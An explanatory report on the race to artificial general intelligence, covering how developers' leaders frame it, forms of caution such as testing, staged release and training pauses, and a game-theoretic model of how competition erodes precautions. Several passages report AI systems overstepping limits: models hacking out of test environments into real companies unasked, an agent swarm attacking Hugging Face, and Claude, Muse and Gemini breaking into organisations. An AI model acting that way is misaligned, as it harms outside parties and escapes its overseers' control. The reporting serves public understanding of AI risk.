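# The race to artificial general intelligence: how AI developers describe it and what it does to caution

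## What AGI is and what is meant by a race to it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches capable humans across most intellectual work. Several companies are trying to build it, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and their leaders have often described the effort as a race. The companies now also talk about superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field.

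A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. Training is the long and expensive computation that gives a model its abilities, and pretraining is its first large stage. The company then puts the model to use, which is called deployment. Deployment can be public, to customers, or internal, to the company's own staff, in which case outsiders may know very little about the model. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its staff relied heavily on an unreleased system, "Model 2", for coding, generating data and many-step tasks that the model carries out by itself. Anthropic had no plans to release the system, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

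Alignment means getting an AI system to act as its developers and users intend. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who asks an AI system to book cinema tickets. The system hacks into the ticketing system and takes seats that other people already hold, which fulfils the request in a way the person never wanted. Developers have no dependable method for preventing such failures. When a researcher named Marks resigned from Anthropic in 2026, Fortune (2026) reported his view that the field has only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". He pointed to models from more than one developer that had hacked their way out of secure test environments and into real companies, though nobody had asked them to. Developers have to guard against both this kind of misalignment and misuse, where a person deliberately uses a working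 system to do harm.

### An unsettled finish line

OpenAI and Google DeepMind define AGI differently. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Dragan and colleagues, writing for Google DeepMind, describe it as "AI that's at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". OpenAI's definition requires systems to be autonomous and to outperform humans rather than just match them. It also refers to economically valuable work rather than cognitive tasks. A system that answered hard questions as well as an expert but needed someone to check on it every hour might be AGI under Google DeepMind's definition but not under OpenAI's.

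METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, lists other definitions of AGI. One from 1997, from work on international security, required systems to be usable in nearly any phase of industrial or military operations. A 2023 Google DeepMind paper replaced a single threshold with five levels, from "Emerging" to "Superhuman".

The definition of AGI matters because companies have attached contracts and promises to the term. Under a clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would have lapsed once AGI arrived. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the wording from 2019 until the clause appeared to end in April 2026. While the clause was still in force, the chief executives of both companies belittled the idea of AGI. The Decoder quoted Sam Altman of OpenAI calling AGI "not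 a super useful term" and Satya Nadella of Microsoft calling it "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for a company to award itself an AGI milestone.

OpenAI's charter has a promise with the same weakness. The company commits to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first. The charter's typical trigger is a better-than-even chance of success within two years, but nobody can judge whether a rival meets that condition without first deciding what counts as success.

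OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, said that people could eventually see it as the start of AGI, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). If companies can recognise AGI only in hindsight, it is of little use to them in judging who is ahead in the race, and even less in judging when it would be safe to stop racing.

### The forms that caution takes

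For a frontier developer, caution comes down to a handful of practices, most of which cost time or revenue.

The most routine precaution is testing before release. Staff check a model for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, and for signs of misalignment. Outsiders sometimes take part. The AI Security Institute (a British government body), METR and Frontier Design examined Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 before the models came out in November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Testing protects people only if a bad result can still change the plan, so the time a company leaves between the test and the launch matters as much as the test.

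In a staged release, a company gives a model to a few users first, or opens up its abilities one at a time. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra. In August 2026 it slowed the release because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities, as Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In September it announced a broad release but limited the strongest of those abilities to trusted testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anthropic instead sells one underlying model in two versions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5* (2026), the public version, Fable 5, has extra guardrails that Mythos 5 lacks, and it can hand suspicious queries on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to another model. Anthropic said this happens in under 5% of sessions.

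Staged release goes back at least to 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2 in steps. The engineer Chip Huyen, quoted in The Decoder's history of the practice, doubted at the time that it had done much good, because others could so easily repeat the work. Huyen thought it might still set a useful precedent. The doubt applies to other models too, because one developer's restraint keeps a dangerous ability out of circulation only until another developer reproduces it.

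A company can also withhold a model altogether. Anthropic did so in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which could find tens of thousands of software vulnerabilities and write the code to exploit them. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that the company would not release the model to the public until it had safeguards for the most dangerous abilities. A model may also go unreleased for reasons other than caution. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it never intended to release. Withholding a model protects better against misuse than against misalignment, since a misaligned model can do damage from inside the company that built it. An Anthropic spokesperson acknowledged that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*.

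Developers can also act before a more capable model exists, by delaying its training. OpenAI disclosed in a November 2026 statement that it had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to do safety and security work, "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic delayed pretraining for a recent model to strengthen its security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. Competition ought to discourage this form of caution most, because rivals keep improving their models during the delay and the company can lose its place among the leaders, whereas a late release loses it sales.

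### A race, racing and race framing

People who say that there is an AI race may mean any of three things.

People who speak of a race to AGI may mean that a contest exists, with rivals close enough to overtake one another and a prize that depends on who arrives first. They may mean that a company is racing, meaning that it acts mainly to reach a capability before others do. Or they may themselves be engaged in race framing, which means describing AI development as a contest with a finish line, rivals and a prize for arriving first, as Google co-founder Sergey Brin did in a 2025 memo to staff.

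Racing, having a close rival and talking about a race do not always occur together. A company can race against a rival that is much further behind than the company believes, or that is not trying to win. An executive can talk of a race to impress investors or discourage regulators while the engineers work no faster than they otherwise would. A company can also compete hard while rejecting the word "race". For example, OpenAI's November 2026 statement favours a market in which many companies succeed over "a race in which one company should emerge as the sole winner", but also says that developers must keep competing, both commercially and nationally.

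Each meaning calls for different evidence. Whether a contest exists depends on how far apart the developers are and what the winner would get. Evidence of racing comes from decisions, such as shortening a test or moving a launch forward to beat a competitor's. Marks's account is also relevant, since he said that companies keep building out of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. He had worked inside one of these companies, but he had just left in protest. Speeches and memos, taken alone, are evidence only of the framing.

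Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) drew an early version of this distinction in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They assessed the dangers of both the race narrative and an actual race, including cut corners on safety and governance and a greater risk of conflict. They thought the narrative also reflected real changes in strategy, with companies competing for a small pool of researchers and China announcing its ambition to lead. A collection of essays from Cambridge University puts more weight on what the talk can cause. Its publisher, the Bennett School of Public Policy (2026), presents it as a challenge to the idea of AI as a zero-sum competition. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, the contributors think the accuracy of the framing matters less than its potential to become self-fulfilling. If they are right, the three meanings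 are also stages, because talk of a race can produce racing and then a real contest.

Critics most fear a race to the bottom, in which competitors lower their precautions in response to one another. For example, two haulage firms that serve the same customers might both give their drivers proper rest and take two days to deliver. If one firm cuts the rest breaks, it delivers in a day and a half and wins orders, so the other cuts its breaks too. The customers then divide between the firms much as before, but both firms' drivers are now tired. Neither firm can restore the breaks alone without losing business.

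The haulage firms have no final prize to win, yet ordinary competition is enough to drive their precautions down. A winner-takes-all prize would only add to the pressure. So a company does not escape the problem by declining to call its situation a race, and OpenAI comes close to conceding this when it asks for shared standards so that the more cautious developers do not fall behind. Testing is the precaution most obviously at stake in AI. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) class race dynamics as a "risk amplifier", something that makes every other kind of AI risk likelier and worse, because they push developers to deploy systems before testing them adequately.

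### The developers in December 2026

The main developers are American. OpenAI makes the GPT models. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes Claude. Google DeepMind makes Gemini. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also train large models, as do DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Baidu in China.

In the second half of November 2026, Anthropic had the strongest public model on a widely followed index that combines many tests. Its Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came second, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was close behind it with 60, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The rankings change quickly. At the start of September, Google's best model was tenth on the same index, below a new model from Meta, whose AI chief publicly taunted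 Google with "gemini who?" (Fortune, 2026). Within about two months, Google took first place with Gemini 4 Carbon and then lost it to Anthropic.

Such rankings cover only the models that outsiders can test. OpenAI and Anthropic both have unreleased models far more capable than anything they sell, according to Axios reporting summarised by Business Today. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had stood since 1859. An unreleased OpenAI model has helped to prove hundreds of other mathematical results. The public does not know which company's internal models are ahead, and the companies themselves may have to guess. OpenAI complains in its November statement that it makes consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories work to comparable standards.

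### Two views of the race

Some people think that describing AI development as a race makes it more dangerous. They argue that the description gives each company a reason to shorten its tests and distrust its rivals, and makes slowing down look like surrender. They also tend to think that the speed of development is a choice, and that companies and governments would choose differently if they stopped seeing one another as opponents in a contest that only one can win.

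On the other view, development will happen whatever any single company does, so the useful question is who leads it. A careful developer that drops out loses its influence and leaves the technology to others. OpenAI makes part of this argument in its charter, where it claims that policy and safety advocacy would not be enough and that it must itself be at the cutting edge. Anthropic's reasoning is similar. According to Vox's 2023 article *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*, its founders left OpenAI to build a company that put safety first, and concluded that leading on safety required building advanced models as well as writing about them.

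Someone could accept much of both views. Talk of a race might raise the danger, and a careful leader might still be better than a careless one. The disagreement is over how rivals respond. If they would keep the same pace regardless, a developer that slows down loses its lead and does little to make anyone safer. If they are hurrying partly because that developer is, then each careful company that joins the leaders makes the others go faster and creates some of the danger it set out to reduce.

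## How company leaders describe the race

In the last week of February 2025, Google co-founder Sergey Brin told the staff who build Gemini in a memo that "competition has accelerated immensely and the final race to AGI is afoot." He thought Google had everything it needed to win if its staff would "turbocharge" their efforts. The New York Times first reported the memo, and The Verge published the full text a day later in *Google’s cofounder tells AI staff to stop ‘building nanny products’*.

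Most of the memo is practical advice. Brin called 60 hours a week the "sweet spot" for productivity, which Fortune (2025) pointed out is 50% longer than a standard week. He warned that people who work much longer can burn out, and complained that those who do the bare minimum demoralise everyone else. He wanted staff in the office at least every weekday, sitting near others who worked on the same problem. He also wanted researchers to prefer simple methods, and not to train a separate model for a job that an existing model could do with a written instruction. They should test many ideas in small experiments before scaling up, he wrote, and nobody should have to wait 20 minutes to run a short program.

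Brin put coding first because he expected AGI to arrive when AI began to improve itself, at first with a lot of human help. He therefore told Google's engineers to use Google's own AI in their work. This kind of self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors, is usually called recursive self-improvement. Anyone who expects it has an extra reason to hurry, because a small lead in coding could grow without further effort.

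In the memo's last item, which bears most directly on caution, Brin wrote that Google's products were "overrun with filters and punts of various kinds" (a punt is roughly when a product dodges a request). He said that the company had to trust its users and "can't keep building nanny products". The Verge took this as an apparent push to remove Gemini's guardrails. That may go further than Brin did, since he named no particular filter, and a filter that blocks harmless questions protects nobody. Still, he doesn't mention alignment or testing for dangerous abilities anywhere in the memo, and he describes the only precautions he does mention as defects.

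Brin had no formal role at Google beyond his seat on the board, but Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind, seems to have welcomed his involvement. A year later Hassabis said that the hands-on return of Brin and his co-founder Larry Page had "been fantastic", and credited them with helping secure the resources for training very large models, according to Fortune (2026). The memo is good evidence of how Brin wanted people to work, but it isn't evidence that anybody shortened a safety test as a result.

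### Four claims about the race

Race framing combines four claims: that there is a finish line, that reaching it first brings a lasting prize, that a rival is close, and that nobody can leave the race. A leader can make some of these claims without the others, and few make all four.

Brin asserted that the race to AGI has a finish line when he called it "final". Hassabis had described the same goal in May 2024, when he said that DeepMind aimed to build a system with "human-level cognitive capabilities", as quoted in 9to5Google's *Sergey Brin says ‘final race to A.G.I. is afoot’*. But he was describing his laboratory's purpose rather than a contest to get there first. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, often talks about a race but puts its end a long way off. In a 2025 podcast interview, he called it "a very long-term race", according to PC Gamer.

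Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now leads Microsoft's AI division, rejects the idea of a race. "We reject narratives about a race to AGI," he wrote in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025), the essay that announced Microsoft's new superintelligence team. In December 2025, he said that a race implies a zero-sum contest with medals for the first three and nothing for the rest, and that he did not think there was "really a winning of AGI", as quoted in Inshorts' *AGI is not a race, no medals for 1st, 2nd, 3rd*. He argued on the podcast Moonshots that science and technology have no winner-take-all finish line, according to TelecomLive's *‘I think there’s no winning of AGI,’ says Microsoft AI Chief*.

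Suleyman objects to the race metaphor more than to the pressure behind it. In the same essay, he acknowledged "immense competitive pressure" and a collective action problem, in which developers of less safe superintelligence might be able to move faster. Microsoft was also behind, so it had little to lose by denying that the race would have winners. Suleyman expected it to take "a good year or two" before his team produced frontier models, according to Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025).

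Company leaders seldom say in public that the first company to reach AGI would keep a lasting advantage. They usually describe AGI as a prize that a country might win or the wrong people might seize. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for example, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), "We must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first." The warning makes sense only if arriving first would bring power that latecomers could not easily undo. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in August 2026 for distributing superintelligence widely instead of "centralizing" it, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China* (2026). He too treated it as a source of power that a few institutions could hold.

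Amodei reportedly describes a prize for companies as well. He often sketches for his staff a future "in which AI companies have the power of nation-states", Nitasha Tiku wrote in The Washington Post, as quoted in The Week's *Anthropic*. Huang's prize is more ordinary. He wants the United States to win "developers worldwide", and a country that lost developers to a rival's technology could in principle win them back.

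Jensen Huang of Nvidia has made the boldest statements about how close China is to America. In November 2025 he told the Financial Times that China was "going to win the AI race". Later the same day he said that China was "nanoseconds behind America", but that it was vital for America to win "by racing ahead", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says China is Going to Win AI Race*. Sam Altman of OpenAI was worried about an American rival, and declared a "code red" in December 2025 after Google's Gemini 3 beat GPT-5 on important tests, according to the newsletter *AI Roundup 147*.

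In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers could slow down together without giving up America's lead (Amodei, 2026). This suggests he thinks the lead over China is large enough to allow a slowdown.

Amodei has been firmest about the fourth claim, that nobody can leave the race. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he described humanity as entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable". By November he was calling a stop or pause in development "both infeasible and undesirable". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, read the January essay as a commitment to racing because others will go ahead regardless. OpenAI comes close to the same claim when it insists that developers keep competing.

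In November 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, criticised industry colleagues for treating superintelligence as inevitable and asking only how to make it safe, which he called "lazy" thinking, according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. "This path is not inevitable," he added the next day, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026). Yet his first post had opened with "Superintelligence is arriving", and Meta is still building it. He appears to mean that the industry can choose how it develops the technology and how much control people keep.

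A dash in the table means that the leader's statements above do not address the claim.

| Leader | Finish line | Lasting prize | Close rival | No stepping out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google (2025) | Yes, AGI | – | Yes, other companies | – |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind (2024) | AGI as a goal | – | – | – |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia (2025) | A long way off | Developers, for the US | Yes, China | – |
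| Suleyman, Microsoft (2025) | No | No | – | Pressure, but open to coordination |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI (2025) | – | – | Yes, Google | – |
| OpenAI (2026) | – | Not for a single company | – | Yes |
| Amodei, Anthropic (2026) | Implied | Implied, for states | – | Yes |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta (2026) | – | Implied, but to be shared | Yes, China | – |
| Alexandr Wang, Meta (2026) | Superintelligence, "arriving" | – | – | No |

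### What leaders use the race for

A chief executive who tells staff about a race usually wants them to work harder or to work on something else. Altman used his code red to redirect staff. *AI Roundup 147* reports that he ordered them to concentrate on ChatGPT, with daily calls and temporary transfers between teams, and shelved plans for advertising, shopping agents and a personal assistant called Pulse. Google had declared a code red three years earlier, when ChatGPT came out. In both cases a close rival was enough to prompt the alarm, even without a finish line to reach first. The projects Altman reportedly shelved were commercial, so the episode is not evidence that OpenAI cut its precautions.

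Amodei used the same alarm to promote Anthropic. At a New York Times event that December, he said Anthropic had not needed a code red, because it sold mainly to businesses, and he described some other companies as "going YOLO" with their spending, according to Tech Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Takes Subtle Shots at OpenAI, Google* (2025). Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and sounding calm can also attract investors.

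The evidence that leaders use the race to raise money is mostly indirect. xAI raised $20 billion to speed up its infrastructure and AI development, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Jasmine Sun wrote in The New York Times, as quoted in The Week, that Anthropic would spend the proceeds of its share sale on computing power to reach recursive self-improvement before its rivals. Anthropic might describe its plans differently. By the autumn of 2026, talk of the race may even have made it harder to attract investors. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggested that spending billions on a race for the biggest models might be a poor sales pitch.

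When company leaders argue about policy, the rival they name is nearly always China. Huang made his November 2025 statement after failing to persuade the Trump administration to let Nvidia sell its powerful Blackwell chips there, according to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang issues China warning after victory lap in Washington* (Combs, 2025). He partly blamed export restrictions for China's prospects, and Nolan (2025) noted in Fortune that he might have a vested interest in saying so. Huang wants American companies to respond to the Chinese challenge by competing in China.

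Amodei draws the opposite policy conclusion from the same rivalry. He thinks democracies must outpace autocracies and should therefore restrict chip exports to China, according to Semafor. Zuckerberg cites Chinese competition to argue for lighter regulation of open-weight models, which anyone can download. AFP's report in Khaleej Times pointed out that this would give Meta an advantage over OpenAI and Anthropic.

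A race with China, even if real, does not settle what a government should do about chips or open models. Each of the three men draws a conclusion that would help his own company. Nvidia would sell more chips, Meta would face fewer rules, and export controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. This doesn't make any of them wrong, but their agreement that a race exists is weaker evidence than it would be if they had nothing to gain.

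Leaders also use the race to explain why they build a technology they consider dangerous. Amodei writes that the "haunting question" in his early career was whether to work on AI at all. Part of his answer was that the size of the risk depends on who builds AI and how. In September 2026, he wrote that refusing to build it "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". This justification depends heavily on the fourth claim, because it fails if the others could be persuaded or forced to stop.

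Amodei does not accept that this means he is racing. He says that Anthropic's "race to the top" means drawing competitors to match one another's safety practices, not hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can also run the race to the top. Amodei grants part of this when he admits that being ahead "accelerates the field".

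### From AGI to superintelligence

Hassabis in 2024 and Brin in early 2025 spoke of AGI, but by November 2025 Suleyman felt that everyone in AI was talking about superintelligence. Companies were putting the word in the names of teams and firms. OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had co-founded a start-up called Safe Superintelligence, and Microsoft chose the phrase "humanist superintelligence" to contrast itself with OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI used the term "superintelligence" throughout its November 2026 statement on the future of AI and did not mention AGI.

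The new word set a more distant goal at about the time models were nearing the old one. It also changed what the winner would get. A company might reasonably hope to sell AI that matches people before its competitors do. But if AI far exceeds people, its owner may not be able to control it, and coming first could be worthless or even harmful. Suleyman wrote that no developer, safety researcher or policy expert he had met had a reassuring answer about how to guarantee that such a system would be safe.

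Yet the expected route to superintelligence also makes a lead look more valuable. If AI systems build their own successors, a developer that is slightly ahead might pull away from the rest, much as Brin's memo implied. A developer who expects this has more reason to hurry, but also more reason to fear succeeding. Altman wrote in 2025 that he could already see a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", as quoted by Business Standard.

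### The turn against racing in autumn 2026

The leaders expressed more fear in 2026. In July, Hassabis warned in an essay that AI capabilities were advancing faster than researchers' understanding of them, according to Business Standard. On September 6, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he had a "strong expectation" that the current pace could continue into recursive self-improvement. He said the industry would have to make sure its alignment and monitoring kept up, or coordinate to slow down when necessary.

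Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. Altman wrote the same day, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," according to International Business Times Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. Elon Musk of xAI wrote only "Dario is right" and reshared a July interview in which he had suggested that competitors review one another's models before release. Hassabis called the essay the "right path forward".

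In November, Altman said it would be "very bad" if companies treated the next four years as they had treated the last four, according to Business Today. In a statement the same month, OpenAI opposed a race with a "sole winner", saying that competition gives people choice and helps to prevent a concentration of power. The statement rejects the lasting prize, one of the four claims, at least as an aim for a single company.

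The leaders have kept more of the race framing than these statements might suggest. OpenAI still describes the most capable systems as vital to countries' security and competitiveness, and Amodei still rules out a pause. They now consider speed more dangerous than they once did, but they have not concluded that the rivals are imaginary or that anyone could safely drop out.

Meta's Zuckerberg opposed a general slowdown and argued that competition would reward caution, because people will not want agents that disobey them. "Any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind," he wrote, as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *META's Zuckerberg, Wang Push Back On Calls To Slow AI Progress*. His argument is stronger for failures that customers can see than for a model that behaves well in ordinary use and dangerously on rare occasions. But Zuckerberg and Wang both opposed "racing towards recursive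 self-improvement" and said that developers should devote most of their computing power to serving users. Meta would give up less than most developers by doing so, since its apps have 3.6 billion users.

Huang moved the other way. In August he said that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). In September he put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero and said development should go "as fast as we can" (CBS News, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*). He added "irrespective of anybody else", but said Nvidia would never ship anything unsafe (The Free Press Journal, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*). Taken literally, this is no longer an argument from a race, because Huang wanted full speed whether or not China was close behind.

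### Changed evidence or commercial positioning

Amodei attributes the shift to a change in the facts. He thinks slowing down "made little sense" in 2023 because developers would have had nothing useful to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and he compares studying them for alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says current models are worth studying. He gives two reasons for acting now: progress had sped up sharply since about the summer of 2026 as AI helped to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to.

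The dates support him up to a point. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on July 21. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Anthropic announced on July 30 that a review of 141,000 test runs had found three organisations that Claude had hacked, and news broke on August 5 that Meta's Muse had hacked another company. All of this came out in the two months before Amodei's essay. Six days after the essay, Google disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies. That disclosure cannot have prompted the essay, but it made the worry look better founded.

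Others think Anthropic is protecting its position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". He notes that Anthropic was winning the race and about to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed slowing down. He also argues that the proposals all benefit Anthropic, partly because they would require its rivals to do the testing and auditing it already does. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto says some readers went further and dismissed Amodei's essay as a marketing ploy ahead of the share sale, but chooses to take his worries at face value.

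Self-interest explains the opposition to the slowdown better than it explains all of the support. Huang sells the chips that faster development requires, and Meta was still trying to catch up. But Musk and Hassabis would not obviously gain from a slowdown that left Anthropic in front, though Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres. Hassabis had also published his warning two months before Amodei's essay, and Google had no flotation to prepare for because its shares have traded for two decades. Self-interest and concern about risk are compatible explanations, because the developer with the strongest models tends to be the first to see what they can do wrong and also has the most to gain from preserving the current ranking.

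Decisions that require a company to give something up are better evidence of motive than essays are, and here the record is mixed. Anthropic completed its initial public offering on November 19, raising a record $81 billion. Amodei announced the delay in training its next model only after that, and it was to last at least six weeks, according to KTVU. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it would be "ill-advised" given safety concerns. But OpenAI's finance chief had told employees a month earlier that a listing could come as early as 2027, according to International Business Times Australia, so Altman may not have been giving up much.

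## Why competitors cut precautions, in theory and in experiments

A developer that sincerely fears a disaster can still take fewer precautions than it would like. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) showed how this happens using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. They assumed that every competitor fears the disaster, knows the odds and calculates correctly, then worked out how much care each one would take. They were writing at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute two years before OpenAI existed, and many later models of AI races build on theirs.

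### One race with one winner

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability c is equally likely to be any value from 0 to μ. Each team chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s, where s is the winning team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster that harms everyone.

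A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity towards its rivals. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The maximum μ determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. At μ = 1, the weakest possible team could draw level with the strongest by dropping all its precautions while the strongest kept all of theirs. At μ = 10, doing so would close only a tenth of the gap.

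Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. Teams could reach it gradually, each reducing its safety precautions a little in response to the others until none would gain by cutting further.

### When no team knows its own strength

If no team knows how capable it or any other team is, all n teams choose the same level of safety precautions, s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that this assumption was close to the truth, because research groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

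A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, changes the result only if this turns a narrow defeat into a win, which requires its capability to be less than ε below its best rival's. Capability can fall anywhere in a range of length μ, so the chance of this is ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team, because its AI works with probability s, and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se. The expected gain from the cut is therefore ε × se/μ.

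The cut also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway. Those cases have probability 1/n, and the cut raises the chance of disaster in them by ε, so the expected loss is ε × 1/n.

Cutting pays while the gain exceeds the loss, so teams go on cutting until se/μ = 1/n, which gives

s = μ/(en).

If μ is at least as large as en, teams take full precautions (s = 1). Otherwise, the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en).

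Enmity raises the risk because it makes a win more valuable. The number of teams matters because it affects each team's chance of winning, and a team's precautions make a difference only if it wins. A team with a one-in-five chance therefore has less reason to take precautions than a team with a one-in-two chance.

When two teams compete with μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, each chooses a precaution level of s = 1/2, and the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the risk is 80%. If there are two teams and enmity is 0.5, both take full precautions and the risk is zero.

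Because all the teams cut precautions equally, the most capable team still wins, as it would if they had all taken full precautions. With two teams and e = 1, the cuts lower each team's expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.25. As in the prisoner's dilemma, both teams would prefer that neither had cut, but neither can bring that about alone.

### When teams know more

Armstrong and colleagues next let each team know its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. They call this private information. In equilibrium, a team chooses

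s(x) = x/(en − e + 1),

up to a maximum of 1. Strong teams are careful because they expect to win anyway, and weak teams gamble. The strongest team still wins, so the dangerous case is the one in which even the strongest team is weak and has therefore gambled. Writing k for en − e + 1, the overall risk is 1 − μn/((n + 1)k) when μ is below k, and kⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) when it is above.

With public information, every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader's choice of safety depends on its margin over the second team, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team would have to lower its own safety to just under s − Δ. Winning would then be worth roughly s − Δ to it, while staying behind is worth s(1 − e). The second team therefore has no reason to overtake as long as s is no higher than Δ/e, and the leader chooses exactly that level, or full safety if Δ is larger than e.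 A leader is therefore less careful when its rival is close. Averaged over all possible margins, the risk is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) when μ is below e. When μ is e or more, the term (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ) is added.

These formulas give the following risks of disaster at μ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
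| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that, in their model, the race is always safest when teams don't know where they stand. A team that doesn't know its position has to choose one level of caution for every situation it might be in. When teams do know, some learn that they are weak or that a rival is right behind them, and those teams take more risks.

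Public information is sometimes safer than private information and sometimes more dangerous. With an enmity of 0.5, it is safer, because a leader that can see it is ahead by half a point has no need to cut precautions. When skill matters more, private information can be safer. With two teams at e = 1 and μ = 2, the risk is 33% with private information and 42% with public. A disaster under private information requires every team to be weak at once, which becomes very unlikely as μ grows, while under public information it only requires the top two teams to be close in skill.

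Adding teams always raises the risk if information is absent or public. With private information and a high μ, adding teams can lower the risk, since a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner. Armstrong and colleagues still thought the most useful way to reduce the number of teams was to encourage groups to merge. They also recommended building trust and sharing discoveries to reduce enmity.

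### How race framing might act on the model

Armstrong and colleagues' model can be read as suggesting two ways that talk about races could make developers less careful, though they did not study such talk.

Describing AGI as a winner-take-all prize should raise enmity, e. An executive who believes that the first company to reach AGI will keep a permanent advantage has reason to see a rival's success as close to ruin, and so does an official who hears that authoritarian states must not build AI first. With two teams at μ = 1, moving from e = 0.5 to e = 1 raises the risk from 0% to 50% if the teams know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own, and from 42% to 67% if they know everyone's. OpenAI's charter should lower e, at least on paper, because a company that would really stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and help it has an enmity towards that rival of about zero.

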